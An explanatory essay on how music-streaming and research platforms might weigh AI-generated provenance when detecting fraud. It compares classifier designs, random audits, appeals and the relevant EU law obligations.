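arXiv, a free archive where researchers post papers before journals publish them, chose a rule that doesn't depend on AI at all. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit only two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so volunteer moderators had to restrain only a few people. Monthly submissions then rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 two years later, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.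 Boboris calls the limit a stopgap.

### Judging behaviour alone

A platform could leave AI provenance out of its misuse classifier and judge accounts only by what they do. Fisher, Howard and Kira take a similar view of moderation rules, which they think should ignore how people made the content.

Fraud teams already have plenty of other evidence. In *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed trust and safety professionals for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. They recommended combining signals from advertisers' behaviour, accounts, payments and content with human review and user reports. They also said that fraudsters are starting to use generative AI tools that are hard to detect, which is a reason not to rely heavily on provenance signals.

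A classifier that uses only behavioural data will miss fraudsters who haven't done anything suspicious yet, such as someone with a new account and one ordinary-looking track. It will also miss bots that imitate real listeners well. And it is unsuited to detecting a forged identity document or a fake photograph of a broken vase, where AI generation is the deception.

The burden falls on honest people who behave unusually, whether or not they use AI. Examples include a sound effects producer who delivers hundreds of short recordings and a musician whose song a stranger adds to a playlist that bots are playing.

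Ignoring provenance doesn't fully prevent a feedback loop. If the classifier is trained on records from when reviewers checked AI uploaders more often, it may still infer AI use from other signals.

### Limiting volume for everyone

AI helps streaming fraudsters mainly by supplying large numbers of songs, so a platform could limit how many tracks each person uploads. If a service had accepted only ten a month, Michael Smith would have had 120 tracks after a year. To get the 661,440 daily streams he planned, he would have had to play each track about 5,500 times a day, which a fraud team could easily notice without working out whether AI made the songs. To upload the 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month in his contract, he would have needed between 100 and 1,000 identities.

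But a limit works only as well as the platform can tell people apart. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large research collaborations to get around arXiv's limit by having different co-authors submit their papers. A fraudster could similarly recruit friends or invent people, so a streaming service would need to check identities. Gurley and Allen favour such checks because they make it harder for repeat offenders to operate at scale. They think a platform doesn't have to stop every fraud, as long as it makes fraud "not worth the effort". A volume limit doesn't stop fraud that needs only one item, such as an email asking a finance director for a wire transfer.

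Volume limits burden honest people who produce a lot. Avasthi (2026) objects that researchers who use AI and laboratory automation can now get from a question to a result in days, and that under arXiv's rule, how much time volunteer moderators have determines how much science enters the record. She also notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. On a music service, a label with a large archive of old recordings could have the same complaint. The service could raise the limit for accounts with a good history, but then newcomers would bear more of the burden.

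A limit that is the same for everyone can't be self-confirming, because it doesn't depend on a prediction about who is a fraudster. Limits could become self-confirming if the platform set lower ones for people it had already flagged, because those people would have fewer chances to show that they were honest.

### Using provenance for reviews but not penalties

In the first section's example, an account had 60 points for its behaviour and another 15 because its music was AI-generated, which took it over the threshold of 70. A platform that wants to use provenance only for reviews needs to keep two scores. The review score includes the 15 points, so it is 75 and the account goes to a reviewer. The penalty score is still 60, so the platform doesn't penalise the account unless the reviewer finds misuse.

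Suppose the reviewer finds that most of the plays come from rented cloud computers, which adds 25 points and raises the penalty score from 60 to 85. The platform can then act on evidence that would also justify penalising someone who had never used AI. If the reviewer finds nothing, the score stays at 60. Reviewers should not see the AI flag until they have decided, because it could affect how they interpret ambiguous evidence.

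This design misses more fraud in the group it checks less. In the earlier example of reviewing AI uploaders first, other uploaders' chance of a review fell from 10% to 5%. Honest AI users mostly lose time, provided the platform keeps paying them during the review. But YouTube's rules let it delay payments for up to 90 days while it investigates, and many musicians would see a delay that long as a penalty.

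Checking some groups more than others can still bias the records, but the platform can fix this with the correction for biased review data if it keeps reviewing some people from every group.

### Using provenance only at upload

A platform could also count AI provenance when an account is new, then reduce its weight to zero as the account builds a record.

Suppose 10% of new AI uploaders and 5% of other new uploaders are fraudsters. Suppose also that a fraudster is half as likely as an honest person to have ordinary listening data in a given month, and that the months are independent. Each month of ordinary data then halves the odds of fraud. After six such months, the probability of fraud is about 0.17% for the AI uploader and 0.08% for the other, so the gap between them has fallen from five percentage points to less than a tenth of a point.

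A classifier that applied Bayes' rule correctly would automatically reduce the suspicion attached to AI origin as an account built up a clean record. One that adds a fixed 15 points for AI origin would still add all 15 for a musician with a clean record of twelve years. Its designer could instead have the points fall to 10 after two clean months and to zero after six.

This design would miss patient fraudsters. Someone could run an account honestly for six months before switching on the bots, or buy a musician's old account. The platform could catch some of them by restoring the extra scrutiny when an account changes its payment details or suddenly uploads far more than usual, as long as it also does this for people who don't use AI.

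The burden falls on newcomers who use AI, but it is temporary. A feedback loop is less likely if the platform accepts their uploads during those months, because the platform learns which newcomers are honest and can correct its estimate.

### A full provenance prior

A platform with a full provenance prior counts AI origin for as long as the account exists, and uses it to decide penalties as well as reviews. It will catch some fraudsters the other designs miss, such as one whose behaviour earns 60 points and who never makes a more obvious mistake.

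A score that adds points for AI-generated music will also miss some fraudsters whom a behavioural score would have caught. If the fraud team can handle only a certain number of flags, it will have to raise the threshold to offset the added points, perhaps from 70 to 74. A fraudster who uses human-made music and scores 72 then escapes. On Deezer, this kind of fraud is probably more common than fraud using AI music, because most fraudulent streams are of music that isn't fully AI-generated. The higher threshold would also help fraudsters who remove the provenance signals from AI tracks.

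This design burdens every honest AI user, including those who can't easily stop using AI, and a good record never exempts them. It is also the most exposed to feedback, because the extra checks produce more recorded fraud, the penalties drive honest people away, and both the checks and the penalties discourage honest labelling.

### Testing the classifier

Whichever design a platform chooses, it should reserve some reviews for accounts picked at random. Suppose a larger version of the invented platform makes 26,000 reviews a year and catches 2,080 fraudsters, a hit rate of 8%, while random reviews have a hit rate of 6%. If it makes 10% of its reviews random, it will catch 52 fewer fraudsters a year.

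In return, the platform gets 2,600 reviews of cases picked at random rather than on suspicion. About 520 would be of AI uploaders, enough to estimate their fraud rate of 10% to within about 2.6 percentage points. The estimate for everyone else would be accurate to within about 0.9 points. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases were picked at random, or they may take less care over them.

The platform can then test whether provenance is useful by training two versions of its classifier on the same past cases, one with the provenance input and one without. It runs both on a random sample of accounts it has reviewed, and sets the thresholds so that both versions flag the same number of accounts. The table shows invented results for 20,000 accounts.

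| | With provenance | Without provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 640 | 625 |
| Honest AI users flagged for fraud | 270 | 160 |
| Other honest people flagged for fraud | 90 | 215 |
| Total flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The version with provenance catches 15 more fraudsters and flags 15 fewer honest people overall, but it flags 110 more honest AI users. The platform has to decide whether the better totals justify shifting more of the wrongful flags onto them.

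The improvement might also be due to chance. Suppose the version with provenance caught 40 fraudsters that the version without it missed, but missed 25 that the version without it caught. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time. The platform should also check whether the version without provenance gives honest AI users higher scores than other honest people. If so, that version may be inferring AI use from other inputs.

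### Expiry dates

A platform that gives weight to AI provenance should record when it measured that weight, on which accounts, and when the weight expires. On the expiry date, the weight should fall to zero unless a new random sample supports it. If the old weight continues by default, a busy team may never recheck it.

A music platform might sensibly recheck the fraud rate every three months. Deezer's maximum fraud rate for AI streams rose from 70% to 85% within a few months, and curl's reports went from mostly worthless to useful in less than a year. Events that could change the fraud rate sooner should trigger an earlier check, such as the release of a popular new music generator or a decision to stop recommending AI tracks.

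### Reasons and appeals

A useful explanation tells people which behaviour led to the decision and whether AI origin played a part. For example, a notice might tell a musician that the service withheld payment for 4,200 plays in October because they came from accounts that played nothing else, and that the AI label on her track didn't affect the decision. She could then look into a promoter she had hired. A notice that mentioned only "suspicious activity" would leave her guessing. This happened to a singer in the DistroKid removals, who was told that he had supposedly infringed a copyright but not whose.

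Platforms worry that fraudsters will use detailed reasons to learn how to avoid detection. This is a fair concern about exact thresholds, but less so about the source of the plays, which a fraudster who runs bots already knows and an honest musician may not.

An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and can reverse it. That person should review the evidence about behaviour before seeing the AI flag. If the appeal succeeds, the platform should correct the account's record from "fraudulent" to "legitimate", or the classifier will keep learning from the mistake. The platform should also compare how often appeals succeed for AI users and for others. A much higher rate for AI users would suggest that the original decisions were too harsh on them. Since many people never appeal, the platform should recheck a random sample of penalties that nobody contested.

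### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some of these safeguards. Under Article 14, online services must explain in their terms, in plain language, what restrictions they impose on users' content and how they use algorithms and human review to moderate it. They must also apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. A platform that penalised people partly because their content was AI-generated would probably have to disclose this, though not the number of points.

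Article 17 requires a service that hosts users' content to give reasons when it removes or demotes that content, stops payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The service must state the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision.

These duties have gaps. A platform does not have to explain a review that restricts nothing. Deezer could argue that it does not have to explain decisions under its recommendation policy either, because AI music does not break its terms. When a musician releases a song through a distributor, the streaming service may only have to give its explanation to the distributor. Article 17 also makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which is meant to cover people who use bots or fake accounts. An honest musician whom a platform mistakes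 for a spammer could therefore get no explanation.

Under Article 20, users of online platforms have at least six months to complain about such decisions for free. The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so the platform can't leave complaints entirely to software. Small companies are exempt from Article 20.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a main source of income would probably qualify as a significant effect, while losing a few recommendations might not. A company can still automate such a decision if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. It can also do so if the decision is necessary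 for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but it must then let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

A company may be subject to Article 22 even if someone else acts on its score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells fraud scores to music distributors.

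None of these articles prohibits a platform from treating AI origin as evidence of fraud, and neither does Article 50 of the AI Act, which is about making AI content recognisable. New generative systems have had to mark their output since 2 August 2026. Ropes & Gray explains that an amendment adopted in June gave systems already on the market until 2 December. That deadline has now passed. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reports that the duty covers text, images, audio and video. Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

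The European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July but noted that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready.

A platform still can't assume that unmarked content is human-made. Cobalt notes that developers don't have to add marks to content that was in circulation before 2 August, so years of unmarked AI music will remain online. Fraudsters can also remove the marks from new tracks. But many honest people who never labelled their work will now upload files that carry a mark automatically. A platform that measured the fraud rate among marked tracks before December should therefore measure it again before using it to judge anyone.
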